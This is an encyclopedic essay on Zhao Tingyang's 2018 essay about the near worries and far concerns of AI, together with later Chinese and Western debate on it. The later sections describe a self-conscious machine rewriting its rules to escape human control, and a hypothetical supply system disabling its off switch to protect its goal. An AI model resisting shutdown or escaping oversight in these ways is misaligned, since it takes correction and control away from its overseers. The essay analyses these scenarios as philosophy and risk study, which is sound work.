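# Zhao Tingyang on the near worries and far concerns of artificial intelligence

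## The 2018 essay and its author

Zhao Tingyang (赵汀阳, born 1961) is a Chinese philosopher best known for a theory of world politics. His long essay on the dangers of artificial intelligence appeared in the fourth issue of 2018 of 哲学动态 (Philosophical Trends), a monthly journal that his own institute publishes. Zhao divides the dangers into near worries (近忧) and far concerns (远虑). The near worries are harms that AI already causes while it is still a tool, such as taking over people's jobs and making new weapons possible. The far concerns are about a machine that would be conscious of itself and much more intelligent than people, and that could bring human existence to an end.

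### Zhao Tingyang and tianxia

Zhao studied at Renmin University of China and at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the state's main research body for the humanities and social sciences. He is now a professor in the academy's Institute of Philosophy and a senior researcher at the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank with a centre in Beijing. Most of his books are on ethics, metaphysics and political philosophy, and he had been publishing for more than twenty years before he wrote at length about AI. The biography accompanying *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities When AI Speaks Its Mind* (2027), the English edition of his book on AI, credits him with three theories: the tianxia system, "co-existence ontology" and "vortex theory". Co-existence ontology is a theory of what exists, in which nothing exists alone, so relations come before individuals. Vortex theory is his account of early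 Chinese history, in which rival peoples fought over the central plain and the contest drew them into one political body.

Tianxia (天下) means "all under heaven". Kings in north China used the word some three thousand years ago for the whole world as a single political realm, and Zhao has argued since his 2005 book *The Tianxia System* that it could be the basis of a future world order. In his view, modern politics has no unit larger than the state. Each state looks after its own interest, international bodies are places where states bargain, and no institution is responsible for the interest of the world as a whole. *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us from Global Chaos*, Zhao's article for the Berggruen Institute, describes the result as a Hobbesian disorder in which everyone has reason to fear everyone else, and criticises Donald Trump for seeing the world as a battlefield rather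 than a shared community. Under tianxia, the world would become one political system that includes every people, and its members would put avoiding mutual harm ahead of maximising their own gain. Philosophers have pressed him on how this would work. Zhao, Feger and colleagues' *Berlin debates*, the record of a discussion at the Free University of Berlin in November 2019, covers equality and democracy, human rights and duties, his use of game theory, and whether he is describing how the world is or how it ought to be. Another difficulty is that a dissenting country could not leave a system that has no outside.

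Outside China, few people who worked on AI knew Zhao's name. Jeffrey Ding was then a graduate student at Oxford and the China lead for the AI governance programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, the research centre founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He translated the essay in 2018 and devoted an issue of his newsletter ChinAI to it. In *The Bostrom of China*, Ding admitted that he had never heard of Zhao until a friend passed the essay on. When he asked a professor of political philosophy about Zhao, she said that Zhao was very influential in China and that she often read his work.

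### The title

The essay's full title is 人工智能“革命”的“近忧”和“远虑”——一种伦理学和存在论的分析, roughly *The "Near Worries" and "Far Concerns" of the Artificial Intelligence "Revolution": An Ethical and Ontological Analysis*. "Near worries" and "far concerns" come from a saying of Confucius in the fifteenth book of the Analects, 人无远虑，必有近忧, which means that anyone who does not think about what is far off will have worries close at hand. The saying has long been a Chinese proverb.

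Confucius did not specify what sort of distance he meant. The eleventh-century writer Su Shi, whom Zhu Xi quotes in what became the standard commentary, took it as distance in space. Su observed that the ground beyond a person's footprint looks useless but nobody could do without it, and that someone whose thoughts do not reach a thousand miles away will find trouble under his own seat. The more common reading is distance in time. On either reading, the saying means that a lack of forethought causes trouble.

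Zhao's essay fits the proverb only partly. In the Analects, 远虑 means thinking ahead, whereas in the essay it means a class of dangers to think about. Neglecting superintelligence also doesn't cause unemployment or AI weapons, which would arrive however much people worried about it. The proverb's advice about attention still applies, because people who deal only with driverless cars and lost jobs will be unprepared when the larger danger is near. The allusion is therefore a reason not to treat near worries and far concerns as rival causes between which a society has to choose.

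Zhao distinguishes near worries from far concerns by the kind of machine involved, though English translations make the distinction sound like one of time. The corresponding chapter in the English edition of his book is titled "Near-term Concerns and Long-term Considerations about Artificial Intelligence", and Ding also writes of near-term and long-term risks. In *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of the Chinese edition, Zhou writes that, for Zhao, the danger of AI lies in its potential for self-consciousness and not in what it can do at present. By that test, a self-conscious machine that appeared next year would be a far concern, while a weapon built fifty years from now would be a near worry if it had no self-consciousness, even if it were far more capable than any today.

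### China after AlphaGo

Zhao wrote at a time when AI had become a public subject in China, largely because of the game of Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, which the Chinese news site Huanqiu likened to a bombshell. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the leading Chinese player, by three games to none. In *人工智能* (2017), a discussion printed by the Shanghai daily 文汇报 (Wen Hui Bao), the humanities scholar Yu Hai remarked that the defeat had set many people worrying about human dignity. He saw it as another blow to human pride, after those from Copernicus, Marx and Freud, but added that AI's abilities were still very limited.

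In July 2017 the Chinese government issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set out three steps for reaching a world-leading level in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. Private investment was also growing. Huanqiu counted 107 investments in Chinese AI projects in the first three quarters of 2017, worth about 20.1 billion yuan, 48.6 percent more than in the whole of 2016.

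Foreign books brought in the more distant questions. A Chinese translation of *Superintelligence* came out in 2015. In it, Bostrom argues that a machine much cleverer than people could escape their control and destroy them. *Homo Deus*, in which the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari imagines humans giving way to something they have made, followed in 2017. Some Chinese scientists were already considering such questions. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI* traces Huang Tiejun's interest back to a 2015 article. Huang, a computer scientist at Peking University, later headed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

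Harari lectured in Beijing on 6 July 2017 and predicted that inorganic beings would gradually replace organic humans. Yu Hai replied in 文汇报 (2017) later that month with an argument close to the central point of Zhao's essay. Yu agreed with Harari that existing machines have intelligence without consciousness, but objected that the prediction assumes the inorganic beings are conscious and fails without that assumption. He thought no one could yet tell whether it was technically possible to give a machine a human kind of mind, but he was confident that future humans would not let their own creation destroy them. Zhao agrees that the mortal danger depends on consciousness but does not share Yu's confidence. He thinks people are quite capable of building a conscious machine, because the modern wish to remake humanity and the competition for advantage both push them towards it.

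### Superintelligence and existential risk

Zhao argues that AI as a tool raises serious moral and social problems, but that none of them threatens humanity's existence as a superintelligence with a will of its own would. Ding's summary lists the four problems Zhao discusses: a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, the estrangement of people from one another, and AI weapons. Since nobody could count on controlling a superintelligence once it appeared, Zhao argues for settling the conditions of safety beforehand. His conditions include a change in world politics as well as technical measures.

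Zhao does not use "superintelligence" in quite the standard sense. In the sense that Bostrom made common, a superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. A machine could meet that definition without any inner life or notion of itself. As Zhou explains it, the "super artificial intelligence" of Zhao's book surpasses general AI (a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work) and is also self-conscious. An opinion article in China Daily in 2026 used the word similarly, describing superintelligence as a life-like entity that would develop autonomous consciousness and whose thoughts humans would often be unable to follow.

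The difference changes what each writer has to show. Bostrom has to show that high ability combined with a badly chosen goal is dangerous, whether or not the machine is conscious. Zhao includes the dangerous property in his definition of superintelligence, so he has to show that machines could acquire it and that ability without it is safe enough to count as a near worry. A reader who takes "superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense throughout will find Zhao describing as harmless some machines that Bostrom would fear.

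An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. The second part of the definition covers outcomes in which people survive, for instance as subjects of a power they can never remove. Ding reports that Zhao regards superintelligence as an existential risk, and Zhao's concerns fit both parts of the definition. He fears that a self-conscious machine might destroy humanity, but he has also written that even under a benevolent one, people would lose sovereignty over their own existence and survive with nothing left to decide.

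This concern with the standing of human beings explains the word "ontological" in the essay's title. Zhao distinguishes an upgrade of technology, which makes a thing better at what it already does, from an "upgrade of existence", which turns one kind of being into a higher kind. Many animals have evolved to near perfection in their functions without becoming anything else, and in his view a computer could likewise improve for a long time and remain a computer. The word "revolution", which he puts in quotation marks in the title, properly applies only if the second kind of upgrade happens. The definition does not settle whether consciousness really marks the border between two kinds of being or comes in degrees.

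### From the essay to the book

Zhao's work on AI runs from 2018 into the period after ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. The main texts, in order, are these:

- The 2018 essay in 哲学动态 contains the whole scheme: the four near worries, the far concern and the safeguards.
- Ding's English translation of 2018 brought the essay to readers who work on AI policy abroad. His accompanying summary introduced the comparison with Bostrom, with a question mark after it.
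- Zhao (2019), in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness*, an eight-page paper in the January issue of the Journal of Dialectics of Nature, took up the step that the essay most depends on, how a machine might come to reflect on its own system and rewrite its rules. He also warned there against teaching machines human desires, emotions and values, on the ground that these are the source of all hostility.
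- "The Infinite Advancement of Technology May Be a Dangerous Gamble", Zhao's chapter in a Chinese volume of March 2020, widened the argument to technological progress in general.
- 人工智能的神话或悲歌 (*The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*), which the Commercial Press in Beijing published in 2022, gathered his thinking on AI into a short book of 155 pages.
- The English edition, with a copyright date of 2027, has a second part on "The ChatGPT Era".

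The 2020 volume shows how Zhao's interests compared with those of his colleagues. It grew out of meetings between Chinese philosophers and AI scientists that the Berggruen Institute had organised since late 2017, and 17 thinkers contributed. According to *Intelligence and Wisdom*, the institute's announcement of the book, the editor Song Bing found many of the philosophers worried about the loss of autonomy to data manipulation and automation, and about the loss of purpose in human life. Confucian scholars seemed the most alarmed, chiefly by robots that provide companionship or care for the old, because Confucian ethics rests on family ties. These are mostly near worries in Zhao's sense. Song also noted a contrasting strand in Chinese thought that does not put humans at the centre of the world and is at ease with change and uncertainty. Zhao's fear for human sovereignty is hard to reconcile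 with that strand, and he does not speak for Chinese philosophy as a whole on the subject. Song wrote in Noema's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that few if any of these discussions had reached Western-language media, which made such differences hard to see from abroad.

The essay's argument forms the second chapter of the 2022 book. According to Zhou's review, the first chapter poses what Zhao calls the problem of "de-existence", the possibility that humans will create a being whose existence endangers their own, and the third returns to self-consciousness along the lines of the 2019 paper. The "myth" in the book's title is the story of a super AI that displaces human beings as the subjects of history, and the "elegy" is what that story means for them.

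The three chapters in the English edition's second part cover the problems about knowledge that AI makes humanity face again, self-reflective consciousness, and a "new enlightenment" built on verbs. Zhao has not since become more confident about remedies. In an endorsement that Fudan University published for Yang Qingfeng's book *Artificial Superintelligence: Risks and Responses*, he wrote that every response strategy has shortcomings and may not work, and that he hoped time would be willing to wait for humanity.

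## Four near worries: cars, work, human relations and weapons

In all four of Zhao's near worries, the harm comes from machines doing the jobs people gave them, not from machines turning against their makers. Ding gives each worry only a phrase in his summary of the essay. Zhao explains some of the reasoning in his later writing, and other Chinese scholars have debated the same subjects.

### Self-driving cars

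Zhao begins with a paradox about intelligent cars, which he distinguishes from the trolley problem. In that thought experiment, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can switch it to a side track where it will kill one. Ding doesn't report Zhao's reasons for the distinction, but the two cases do differ in who chooses and when. The bystander, who is in no danger, makes one choice on the spot about strangers. A carmaker chooses years ahead for every car it sells, and its rule may sacrifice a customer, who can refuse to buy the car.

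The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem* presents a version by the philosopher Jason Millar. A driverless car is approaching a tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child wanders into its path. The car can keep going and kill the child, or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill the passenger. An override would not help, because the passenger may have no time to use it. If there were five pedestrians in the road instead of one child, and only the number of deaths mattered, the car should swerve.

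Somebody has to write that rule into the software. Millar argues, by analogy with medical ethics, that the people who buy the cars should decide. Luo and Mei, in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Function Without High-Order Moral Algorithms?*, want the government to impose one ethical setting on the whole industry, chosen through wide public discussion. A common standard would stop buyers from shopping for the car that protects them best, but they could still keep their old cars and drive themselves.

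That possibility matters because the safety case for driverless cars depends on people using them. Chu Chencheng, a criminal lawyer at Anhui University, attributes 90 percent of accidents with human drivers to human error. Suppose that drivers in some city have 100 accidents a year, each killing one person, and that self-driving cars would prevent 90 of them. Suppose also that the city would see one case a year like that of the five pedestrians. A rule that protects pedestrians saves four lives in that case. But if the rule puts off one driver in ten, about nine of the preventable accidents happen after all, and the city loses more lives than it saves. People who care only about saving lives could therefore prefer a rule that kills five instead of one whenever it applies, for a reason that is absent from the trolley problem, where the number of deaths doesn't depend on whether people buy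 the vehicle.

The law makes the choice even harder. Chu argues that programmers who put the passenger first could not easily plead necessity, the defence that someone did harm to avert a danger. Putting pedestrians first does not suit the market, and he does not think the passenger's consent would justify it either. He turns instead to the doctrine of permitted risk. Under this doctrine, the law would not attribute the death to the programmers if self-driving cars bring a general benefit and the programmers have met the duties of care set by legislation. This would protect them from prosecution, but it would not determine who should die.

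Cai Mengjian (2022), in an article on collision dilemmas in the same law journal, argues that the car has a duty to take the danger on itself, so killing innocent road users cannot count as necessity. The car must avoid them while harming its own passenger as little as possible. If the pedestrians caused the danger, for example by running onto a motorway, the car may hit them and the defence of necessity applies. On this account the number of pedestrians matters less than who created the danger, which is another departure from the trolley problem.

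Some philosophers think the whole discussion is a mistake. In *Autonomous Vehicles Without High Order Moral Algorithms*, Li argues that the self-driving dilemma is no deeper than the trolley problem. He separates first-order algorithms, which recognise traffic law and serve safety, efficiency and comfort, from higher-order ones, which apply a moral theory such as utilitarianism. Li thinks a car needs first-order algorithms to be an expert driver, and that a moral theory would only make it drive worse. Luo and Mei reply that rules about traffic law and comfort are not moral algorithms, and that the makers have fixed responsibility in advance whether or not the car has any.

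Li is right that good driving will save far more people than a good answer to a rare dilemma. But a car with no moral theory will still hit someone when it can't stop. If its instructions are to brake and stay in lane, it will hit the five pedestrians, and the engineers who chose those instructions will have decided who gets hit without discussing it.

### Unemployment

Ding credits Zhao with "an interesting take" on unemployment, namely that Marx failed to predict high technology. Taken literally, the claim is hard to defend, because Marx foresaw a good deal of automation. Liu Haijun (2021), a Marxist scholar at Tianjin Normal University, quotes passages from the manuscripts for *Capital* in which Marx describes workers who have stepped to the side of the production process and only supervise and regulate it. Marx expected machinery to reduce necessary labour to a minimum and leave everyone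 with free time.

The claim is stronger if "high technology" means machines that take over thinking as well as physical work. Marx's capitalist needs workers because his profit comes from their unpaid labour. Workers exploited in this way can at least strike. If machines can also plan, supervise and design, an owner may not need most people, and those he doesn't need can't put pressure on him by refusing to work. Liu sees the beginnings of this change in firms that use AI, where a customer's order can generate the production plan automatically, so the firm can do without many of its middle managers. Earlier technology moved workers from farms to factories and then to services, and Liu asks where they could go next.

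The forecasts Zhao collects are alarming but inconsistent. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimate that 47 percent of American jobs are at risk, compared with 35 percent in Britain and 49 percent in Japan. According to a Chinese estimate, AI will affect about 77 percent of the country's workers over twenty years. AI can affect a job without abolishing it, and the numbers depend heavily on how each researcher distinguishes the two.

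Zhao later wrote that he did not expect unemployment to be a major problem, since societies had recovered each time from the mass unemployment that came with the industrial revolution, automation and the internet. But he has also noted that Marx took labour to be the essence of humanity. If Marx was right, people without useful work lose something that even a generous allowance does not replace.

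In *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, Yuan (2021) of Sun Yat-sen University answers Zhao from historical materialism, Marx's theory that the way a society produces things shapes the rest of its life. Yuan quotes Zhao's warning that AI could bring about the end of humanity, or at least of human history. He thinks such fears assume that an AI is a kind of person with superior powers. He sees it instead as "machine 2.0", a product of human labour with no purposes or needs of its own, so any harm it does must come from how people use it. Under capitalism, he argues, the owner keeps the gains and the displaced worker loses their livelihood. Under common ownership, the same machine would give workers free time to hunt in the morning and fish in the afternoon, as Marx and Engels imagined. Liu says more bluntly that the problem is having no income, not having no work.

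This is a persuasive account of poverty amid automation. A machine that doubles output does not determine who gets the extra output, and a society could share it out. Yuan is less convincing when he concludes that China's socialist system has removed the major risks at the root. Private investors were putting billions of yuan into Chinese AI companies when Zhao wrote, and workers dismissed by those companies face much the same problem as dismissed workers in the United States.

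Liu's formula also fails to address the loss of purpose. Harari, who wrote *Homo Deus*, predicts that a "useless class" will live on public support and pass the time with drugs and computer games. Liu replies that private ownership makes people appear useless, and he expects people with secure incomes and real leisure to develop their abilities for their own sake. Some surely would. But much of the satisfaction of work comes from doing something that another person needs, and changing who owns the machines, as Yuan and Liu propose, would not restore that need if the machines still did everything better.

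### Human relations

Zhao's worry that people will become estranged from one another has deeper roots in his philosophy than the other three. Following Confucius, he holds that people become fully human by recognising others as human, not through any inner nature, so relationships come before essence. Anything that weakens relationships would therefore change what people are, as well as how they spend their time.

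People put up with each other partly because they need each other for help when they are ill, for conversation and for comfort. But other people get tired, disagree and want something in return, so a machine that is always available and never asks for anything would often be the better choice for someone who wants company that night. Each such choice removes an occasion when another person would have been needed. If millions of people choose this way, human company may become harder for each of them to find, though none of them wanted that. Zhao makes the same complaint about modern life in general, that what is reasonable for individuals does not add up to what is reasonable for everyone.

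In a January 2025 Asia Society podcast, the speakers said AI was already meeting people's emotional and conversational needs but still lacked long-term memory and a deep understanding of a user's personality. They expected long-term AI companions within two to three years, and thought it would become common to turn to AI after a loved one's death.

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, is the best-known company in this business. Families sued it over the deaths of underage users, and in November 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

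The case supports Zhao only in part. The lawsuits were about deaths, and they can't show whether companions draw people away from friends and family or mainly attract people who had few to begin with. The restriction on minors does show that a companion belongs to a company, which the image of a perfect servant obscures. A teenager who had confided in a character for months could lose it because the company changed its rules.

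Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun (2026), Marxist scholars at Nanjing University, describe a different route to estrangement. In *The Automation of Social Production and Its Consequences*, they argue that a society equipped with AI tends towards relations that have pressure but no density. People watch one another constantly, and the picture of society on their devices comes to dominate their actual dealings. Zhao warns that people may stop needing each other, whereas Hu and Wang describe people who can't avoid being watched by each other and are still not close. Hu and Wang also see the change as a stage in the automation that began with industry. If they are right, AI has sped up an estrangement that was already under way, and making chatbots more polite would not reverse it.

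### Weapons

Zhao counts AI weapons among the lesser dangers because they are still tools. He has since written that people can control any machine that lacks self-awareness, so greater power does not make such a machine more threatening. This makes sense only if the threat is that humanity as a whole loses control, since a more powerful weapon still puts the people it is used against in greater danger.

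The second danger is serious. In *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations in the Next Ten Years*, Huang Zhong (2019) expected AI to leave the balance of military power much as it was for the time being, but to start a new arms race and make armed conflict worse. He thought it would make Western states readier to attack small and medium-sized countries, and would increase the risks of terrorism and nuclear proliferation. One reason to take the prediction seriously is that a government that sends machines instead of soldiers has fewer deaths to justify at home. This applies to any government with such weapons, not only Western ones.

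Yuan and Liu extend their argument about ownership to war. Yuan traces the danger to rivalry between capitalist states, which he thinks will last as long as capitalism does, and Liu holds that without private ownership countries would have no fundamental conflict of interest. Conflicts between socialist states count against this argument. China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969, and China invaded Vietnam in 1979. Zhao's explanation, that no common authority restrains states, fits these conflicts better because it does not depend on the form of ownership.

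In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed who may set limits on such weapons. Anthropic had sought assurances that its model Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that endanger security, and Anthropic sued.

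The quarrel fits Zhao's category well because two groups of people disagreed about the use of a tool, and neither proposed leaving the question to Claude. It also shows that human control is little comfort, since the two groups could not agree on which of them should have it.

### What makes a worry near

A worry does not count as near because of its date, as the example of a weapon built fifty years from now showed. The four worries also differ in the scale of harm. Yuan thinks a war fought with AI weapons, especially combined with nuclear ones, could lead humanity to destroy itself. If he is right, a near worry can also be an existential risk, and Zhao was wrong to suppose that only a self-conscious machine could threaten human existence.

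Human decision is a better candidate, but its role differs among the four worries. For driverless cars and fully autonomous weapons, people make the decisions earlier, when they write the rules. No human decides at the moment the car swerves, and the weapon is designed to fire without human approval. Unemployment and estrangement result from many separate decisions by employers, customers and lonely people, none of whom was aiming for either outcome.

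Zhao's test for self-consciousness is whether a machine can reflect on its own rules and replace them. All four worries are near because the machines involved cannot do this, but that inability does not guarantee that people can control them. Two opposing swarms of drones with no consciousness, each following fixed instructions to respond to an attack, could turn a small clash into a war before any officer had time to intervene.

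## The far concern: a machine that can reflect on itself

The drones in that example would keep firing because they could not question the instruction to fire. Zhao's far concern is a machine that could question its instructions. He thinks such a machine could also replace its instructions, and that people would then be unable to control it.

### The argument step by step

Set out as premises, the argument of the 2018 essay runs roughly like this:

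1. Today's AI follows rules that people gave it. It may follow them better than any person could, but it cannot ask whether they are good rules.
2. A machine that could make its own system an object of thought would know how to give that system new rules.
3. People control a machine through its rules, so a machine that replaced them would escape that control.
4. If the machine also greatly exceeded human ability, people could not win control back.
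5. Human beings would then no longer decide what happens in the world, even if the machine let them live.
6. Such a machine is possible, and people have motives to build it.

These premises lead to the warning Yuan quotes about the end of humanity, which Zhao calls irreparable. The wording about new rules comes from Zhao's 2019 paper, but he already saw that danger in 2018, since one of the safeguards in Ding's summary would destroy an AI that tried to modify its own programming.

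The Fudan philosopher Yang Qingfeng (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, an article that disputes the idea that AI develops continuously, reports that Zhao regards superintelligence as a "super Turing machine". A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols according to a fixed table of instructions. Zhao's term suggests a machine that is not bound by its table. Ordinary computers already store their instructions as data and can alter them while running, but fixed lower-level rules govern how they do it. Nobody thinks a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, is self-conscious, though it can process its own source code.

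A machine's reliance on fixed low-level rules does not necessarily refute Zhao's argument, because brain cells also obey physical laws and people still change their minds. But the compiler example shows that handling its own rules is not enough for a machine to reflect on itself. It also has to judge those rules and find some of them wrong.

A machine that can replace its rules might still keep them, just as someone brought up to tell the truth can examine that rule for years and decide it is a good one. The ability to replace its rules therefore means that a machine could escape control, but Zhao still needs a reason to think it would. He could answer that the possibility is enough, since a society should guard more carefully against a loss it can never repair than against one it can.

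The "upgrade of existence" does not supply the missing reason. Yang explains that an upgrade happens when a new technology or institution opens up new ways of living and defines a new possible world. Writing and money seem to qualify, and both left humans in charge. For superintelligence, Yang prefers the term "leap of existence", adapted from Kierkegaard's leap of faith, because "upgrade" sounds like more of the same. He also thinks that humans and machines could reach a kind of contract that would benefit both. Zhao's pessimism depends on the machine having aims that conflict with human ones.

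### What the 2019 paper adds

Zhao's January 2019 paper defines self-consciousness by two functions. Qin Zizhong (2022), a philosopher at Hainan University, quotes both in *Mind and Limits of Artificial Intelligence*. The first is the ability to express each thing and everything, so that anything can become an object of thought. Zhao says this makes consciousness the same size as the world. The second is the ability of consciousness to take itself as an object. A person who does this can analyse thinking as a system with its own basic settings and rules, and find out what that system can and cannot think.

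Both functions depend on language. Zhao therefore worries about a machine that invents its own all-purpose language, as powerful as a human natural language. He writes that such a machine could do anything it wanted.

The paper lists Gödel among its keywords, and his work fits the part about limits. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains statements that the system can neither prove nor refute. To see this, a mathematician has to reason about the system from outside. Machines can do some of this too. In 1986 Natarajan Shankar used a computer to check a proof of Gödel's theorem, but this gave the program no power to revise its own workings. Reasoning about the limits of a system is thus easier than reasoning about one's own limits and acting on the result.

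The paper's best-known claim is that the danger of AI will come from its self-consciousness "rather than its capacity". Taken strictly, this contrast fails, because reflection is itself a capacity, and Zhao calls it one in the next sentence. He presumably means that skill at tasks is harmless until a machine can decide for itself which tasks to do. But a reflective machine no cleverer than a small child could not end human history, so it would need skill as well as reflection, as the fourth premise requires.

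Zhao thinks an AI would be most dangerous if it had human desires and values. This warning supplies the motive missing from the 2018 argument. A machine that cares about nothing has no reason to rewrite its rules or to keep them. One that had picked up ambition or a fear of death from people would have a reason to resist being switched off. But if hostility requires desires, as Zhao holds, self-consciousness alone does not produce it, and the danger comes from both self-consciousness and desires, although Zhao's slogan names only one of them.

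### Qin Zizhong's forest ranger

Qin broadly accepts the two functions but objects that Zhao has only defined human self-consciousness, without showing how a machine might acquire it or how anyone could test for it. He thinks reflection is the hard part. He considers the language requirement already within reach, since a computer language can describe indefinitely many things and a machine may only need to express enough things, not everything.

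Qin looks for the origin of machine self-consciousness in machines with some freedom to adjust their own goals. Suppose a robot can reach its target by two routes, one of which carries a 50 percent chance of losing an arm. Qin says that if the robot picks the safe route without a programmer telling it to, its choice comes close to the basic judgement of a self-conscious person. He calls this process unsupervised learning, but that term usually means finding patterns in unlabelled data. The process he describes is closer to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards that its designers define.

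His test follows the same idea. He rejects Turing's test, in which a machine passes if a questioner takes it for a human, because it rewards programs for deceiving people and doesn't show whether they are self-aware. He instead imagines an AI forest ranger called Azhi, a modified descendant of AlphaGo. Each action has a goal value from 0 to 10, for what it achieves in the forest, and a self value from −10 to 0, for the damage it does to Azhi. Each first-stage action leads to a particular second-stage action, so action 2-1 follows action 2.

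| Stage | Action | Goal value | Self value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 10 | −10 (program damaged) | 0 |
| First | 2 | 6 | −1 (lower efficiency) | 5 |
| First | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| First | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 2-1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Second | 3-1 | 8 | −3 (hardware damaged) | 5 |
| Second | 4-1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Azhi always picks action 1, it pursues its goal regardless of what happens to it, and Qin classes it as lacking self-consciousness. He eliminates 4-1, which has the lowest total and would suit a robot that kept itself safe by doing no work. That leaves 2-1 and 3-1, which both total 5. If Azhi settles on 2-1 after training, Qin concludes that it is aware of preserving itself, at least functionally. He adds that the two stages are only an illustration and a real test might need more.

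The same choice has a far simpler explanation. If the program multiplies every self value by 1.1 before adding it up, action 2-1 still scores 5, but 3-1 scores 8 minus 3.3, or 4.7, so the program picks 2-1. With a multiplier of 0.9, 3-1 scores 5.3 and wins. If the program compares whole routes instead, the two tie at 10 without a multiplier, and a multiplier of 1.1 puts the safer one ahead by 9.9 to 9.7. The choice that Qin takes as a sign of self-awareness therefore requires only a slightly heavier penalty for damage, much like the one a robot vacuum cleaner applies when it turns back at the top of the stairs.

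Qin would reply that nobody gave Azhi this preference and that it emerged in training. But in describing the set-up, he specifies the range of self values and ranks what Azhi has to lose, with its program first, then its body, then its arms. The designers have therefore already defined what counts as damage. Training may settle how much the damage matters in a given situation, but a system can learn that without considering whether the answer is right.

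Beings that do reflect can also fail the test. A human ranger who walks into a fire to rescue a colleague chooses something like 8 and −3, perhaps after thinking hard about what her life is worth. Qin partly avoids this problem by comparing Azhi with ordinary people in the same situation. The machine passes if an independent judge can hardly tell its work from theirs. But this makes imitation the standard again, which is what he objected to in Turing.

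A test of Zhao's second function would have to check whether Azhi could reconsider the values themselves. Qin ranks teammates above wild animals and wild animals above trees. If a ranger came to doubt this order and changed how it worked as a result, it would be doing what Zhao describes.

### Intelligence and consciousness

Jiang Yi (2019), a philosopher at Shanxi University, had warned about this kind of confusion in *A Conceptual Analysis of the Distinction between Artificial Intelligence and Self-Consciousness*. He argues that the real issue in the Chinese debate is how to distinguish AI from self-consciousness, which has to be settled before asking whether AI is self-conscious. Scientists and philosophers often use "consciousness" for different things, so he wants to separate consciousness from intelligence first. Analytic philosophers have often handled such disputes by "semantic ascent",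 moving from talk about things to talk about words. Jiang thinks that strategy has failed here and recommends returning to talk about the things themselves.

Azhi's choice shows intelligence applied to the robot's own body, which is not evidence of consciousness under Jiang's distinction between the two. The distinction also raises the question of whether the abilities Zhao describes would show consciousness, because expressing everything and analysing one's own rules both sound like intelligence.

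Two of the critics who deny that machines are conscious rely on the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following an English rulebook. He understands none of his answers, but they satisfy the people outside. Yuan compares AlphaGo to this man because it beat Lee Sedol without knowing it was playing Go. He quotes Marx's remark that human beings make their own life activity an object of their will and consciousness, which is very close to Zhao's second function. So Yuan and Zhao largely agree on what sets people apart, but disagree about whether a machine could have it.

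Yuan adds that AI cannot create anything beyond its algorithm. AlphaGo is a difficult case for this claim, because in its second game against Lee it played a move that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. Zhai (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Lacks Consciousness*, argues that consciousness depends on subjective experience and on the biology of the brain, so a machine can only simulate the functions of consciousness. He distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, or what an experience feels like to the one who has it, from access consciousness, which makes information available for reasoning and action.

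Zhao's best reply would be that his argument needs only the functional kind of consciousness. His two functions describe what a mind can do, not how anything feels. A machine with no inner experience could still examine its goals, replace some and act on the new ones, and it would be just as dangerous to the people in its way. In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, Wang and Ma (2023) explain the general principle with a mousetrap. Anything that turns free mice into caught mice is a mousetrap, whatever it is made of. Functionalists likewise define mental states by the job they do, and Wang and Ma infer that a machine could in principle be conscious. Zhao does not need that inference, because goal revision would be dangerous whether or not it counted as consciousness.

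The reply raises a problem for Zhao, because abilities come in degrees. A machine might revise its plans readily, its intermediate goals sometimes and its final goals never. Zhao would then have to replace his picture of a new kind of being that arrives all at once with a scale, and say how far along it the danger begins. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who describes superintelligence in similar terms in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), faces the same question.

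### Danger without reflection

Bostrom argues that a machine can be dangerous without questioning its goals. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine could pursue something trivial. He also argues that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival, which he calls instrumental convergence.

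A system whose only goal is to keep a hospital's shelves full might predict a 95 percent chance of success if it keeps running and 60 percent if the engineers switch it off. If it can disable the switch, and its designers gave it no reason to leave the switch alone, disabling it is the better choice. The same calculation would favour disabling the switch if the goal were making paperclips. The system has to represent itself as one of the things that affect the shelves, but it never evaluates whether full shelves are worth having.

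Bostrom also counts keeping one's present goals among these common means, since a machine that no longer aimed to fill the shelves would probably leave them empty. He therefore fears a machine that will not let anybody change its goals, whereas Zhao fears one that gives up the goals people set. The reflection that Zhao dreads can create danger, but a little of it might also reduce the danger in the hospital. The system might notice that full shelves matter only because patients need supplies, and let the engineers get on with their work. Nothing guarantees this, because a machine would judge its goals by whatever other goals it had.

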